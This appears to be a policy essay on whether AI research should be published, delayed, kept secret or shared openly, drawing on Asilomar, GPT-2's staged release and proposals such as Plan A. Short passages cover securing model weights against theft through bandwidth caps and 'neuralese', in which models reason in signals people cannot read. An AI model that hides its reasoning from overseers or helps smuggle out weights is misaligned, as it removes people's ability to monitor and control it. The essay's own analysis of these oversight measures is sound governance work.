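Biologists in the 1970s paused some risky experiments but did not restrict publication. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes. As far as anyone knows, laboratories doing open research complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions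 for riskier experiments, but advised against a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the advice into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The pause held partly because it was short and required little of scientists. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and their scientists expected to resume once they had agreed on precautions. Hardly any companies had a stake in the work yet. However, the Soviet government was secretly starting a programme to engineer more dangerous germs, which a letter in a scientific journal would not stop.

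AI developers have no equally good way to contain a training method once others know it. Berg's group could simply stop, whereas AI developers work for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2026, 1,400 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. As *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* recounts, they wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

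### Review and delay

AI conferences ask authors about harm but rarely block papers because of it. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors whether their paper discussed its possible harms and described safeguards for releasing anything open to misuse. They could answer no if they gave a reason. ICML, another large conference, required a statement on wider impact, but its template included a stock sentence that authors could use to say that nothing needed highlighting. Rejecting a paper would also often come too late to stop a method from spreading, because most authors post their papers online before a conference decides.

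Funders have more leverage because they can act before the work begins. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has made applicants discuss their project's risks to society with a panel before it releases grant money. In the scheme's first year, more than half of the applicants who answered a survey said the discussion had influenced their project's design. But the scheme reaches only people who need grants, and companies pay for their own frontier research.

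Companies also publish little that a conference could check. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports on a study which found that more than half of the 317 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion at any point up to 2025 had never led a scientific paper. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, of whom eight had led five or more. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now describe their work, so it understates what they disclose, but it does show that a check on papers alone would miss a lot.

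In the best-known experiment in staged release, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a February 2019 paper but withheld the full weights, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions over nine months while it watched for harm, and reported no strong evidence of any. Two graduates of Brown University needed only about six months to train and publish a model of the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the weights gave OpenAI some time to watch for misuse, but publishing the method limited that time.

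Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo delays publication of the method itself. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a European AI company objected that such rules would stifle innovation. A six-month delay on every paper would provide a one-time safety benefit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, people who learn only from papers would always need about 1.7 times as much compute as they otherwise would. A compute cap set a hundred times below what a dangerous capability currently needs would keep it out of their reach for 4.7 years instead of 4.2.

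Delay works best when somebody can use the time to fix the problem. Google's bug-hunting team normally gives software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first half of that practice with their code-breaking results when they told the US government and held back their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, since those dates might help a rival judge how strong a model the work requires. A cheaper training method has no equivalent of the software maker to warn, so reviewers would do better to focus on papers that expose a particular weakness.

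### Secrecy for national advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for national secrecy in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that American laboratories were leaving their most valuable ideas almost unguarded, and that these ideas could help China as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He expected the government to eventually run the decisive project. He also thought secrecy would improve safety, because a country with a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing its lead.

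Later proposals have also stressed national competitiveness. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Mark and Scher give competitiveness as one reason for classifying AI research. The NSA reportedly plans to require security clearances for AI work on cryptography, for similar reasons.

The argument about slack is serious, and *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), supports part of it. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the front. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a careful team in a tight race would lose its lead to a team that skipped the work. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower.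 More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each had an independent 10% chance of pressing on without safeguards, the chance that at least one would is 41% with five competitors and 88% with twenty.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The safety work in Bostrom's hypothetical would use up all of that time. Secrecy might lengthen the lead, but laboratories in both countries would still be improving their models, and the leader would have to choose to use its lead for safety work. That might be hard for a government that had justified secrecy by the need to win.

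The main objection is that secrecy intensifies the race it is meant to help win. Each side has to guess what the other is doing, and officials tend to plan for the worst. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. American investigators did not learn how little Germany had done until late 1944, and the project continued after that. Secrecy also gives each company a reason to look for better algorithms, because a method its competitors can't copy is one of its main advantages.

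Publishing everything doesn't address Bostrom's worry about crowded races, though. The two arguments conflict only if a government has no other way to slow its competitors. With an enforceable agreement, it would need a lead less and could allow more openness.

### Rivals who open their research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes an agreement called Plan A as a rival to MIRI's plan. Under Plan A, governments would monitor large clusters and allow publication. The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls for publishing nearly all algorithms, code and experiments from frontier projects. Model weights and some of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres, where even the companies' researchers couldn't see them directly. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models.

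The plan would make weights harder to steal by capping outgoing data at about one megabyte a second and posting a copy of everything that left. At one byte per weight, a thief using the entire connection would need about a month to smuggle out a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

Sharing research openly would weaken the motive to race, since competitors would see any new method at once and no company could gain a private advantage from it. The plan's example is "neuralese", a way for models to reason in internal signals that people can't read. Most researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case another does. If everyone's research were visible, companies could see that nobody else was developing neuralese.

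Outsiders could also check the companies' claims. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at METR, describes how far current practice falls short of this. METR has to show in advance why each fact it wants to publish bears on the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. Company lawyers then review the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the author's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

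The evaluator concedes that full openness would more or less wipe out the companies' intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China, and expects a weaker system of outside auditors instead. The plan's designers expect resistance from leading companies and much of the US executive branch. They also worry that companies might avoid safety tests if they couldn't hide embarrassing results.

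Openness would also help hidden projects. The AI Futures team compared its plan with two more secretive ones, in which researchers would work inside a security boundary. It made what it calls very rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak from each.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Years for a hidden project to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 6 |
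| Publish redacted reports; researchers come and go | 47% | 9 |
| Seal researchers and auditors inside | 14% | 30 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes threefold progress a year inside the monitored projects and a hidden project that learns only from leaks. On these assumptions, progress under full openness would have to be about a fifth as fast as under the sealed arrangement to leave a hidden project no better off. The team does intend to slow progress by having the United States and China limit how fast algorithms improve and, if they choose, forbid particular ones. It describes this as its main protection against leaks. Plan A therefore restricts some research itself, though people could publicly debate which methods to ban.

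A smaller proposal would share models and keep methods private. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes requiring laboratories to offer any model they use internally to researchers at competing laboratories. A company would gain less from automating AI research if its rivals could use the result. The rule could start in the United States, and inspectors would have to check much less than under Plan A. Its author admits that the rule would probably speed up progress at first by bringing lagging companies back into the race. Those companies could also train their own models on the shared models' answers, which would undo some of the benefit of keeping weights private.

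Lawfare has published an even bolder proposal for a joint laboratory that would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American company and a leading Chinese one. Official talks are not close to adopting any of these ideas. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to limit themselves to a modest exchange of technical practices and to leave open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Even that could help. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that knowing more about each other's safety practices could ease some of the pressure to race. Bostrom likewise thinks openness about safety methods and developers' goals looks good on balance, even where openness about algorithms might not.

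### Alongside a ban on releasing weights

| Option | What it could stop | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' restraint | A few results or experiments, for a limited time | Lost credit and slower checking | Failed in 1939, held in 1940 and 1974 |
| Review and delay | Copying, for the length of the delay | Slower science and fewer outside checks | GPT-2, matched in about six months |
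| National secrecy | Some transfer of methods to rivals | A stronger motive to race, and less scrutiny | The nuclear record, which is disputed |
| Mutual openness | Hidden leads | Company secrets, the US lead, and help to hidden projects | No trial between rival powers |

Reviewing and delaying papers would fit most easily with a ban on releasing weights. Journals and funders could ask researchers to briefly delay papers that expose a specific weakness, and governments could allow everything else to be published. Exchanging safety findings would also fit, because they reveal little that would help anyone rebuild a withheld model.

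National secrecy would keep the weight ban effective for longer, since outsiders would have fewer methods for building a substitute, but it would also leave the leading laboratories free to race. Full openness would leave them less free to race, but it would shorten the ban's useful life unless governments also monitored large clusters, as they would under Plan A.

Supporters of a full halt would object that restraint, delay and national secrecy all let the leading laboratories, which they fear most, keep finding better methods. They could welcome Plan A's monitoring and still distrust its openness. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a post from the plan's defenders, estimates that the deal has around a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading, and that a hidden project would have about a 10% chance of reaching an extremely capable AI undetected over the same period. If the deal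 collapsed, every method published under it would still be public, and many more countries and companies could join the race that followed.

The AI Futures team considers bad regulation a bigger danger than hidden projects, and thinks officials would regulate better if the whole field could check their reasoning. MIRI's supporters doubt that any regulator, however well informed, could make continued progress safe. They see public debate as useful mainly if it leads to a decision to stop.
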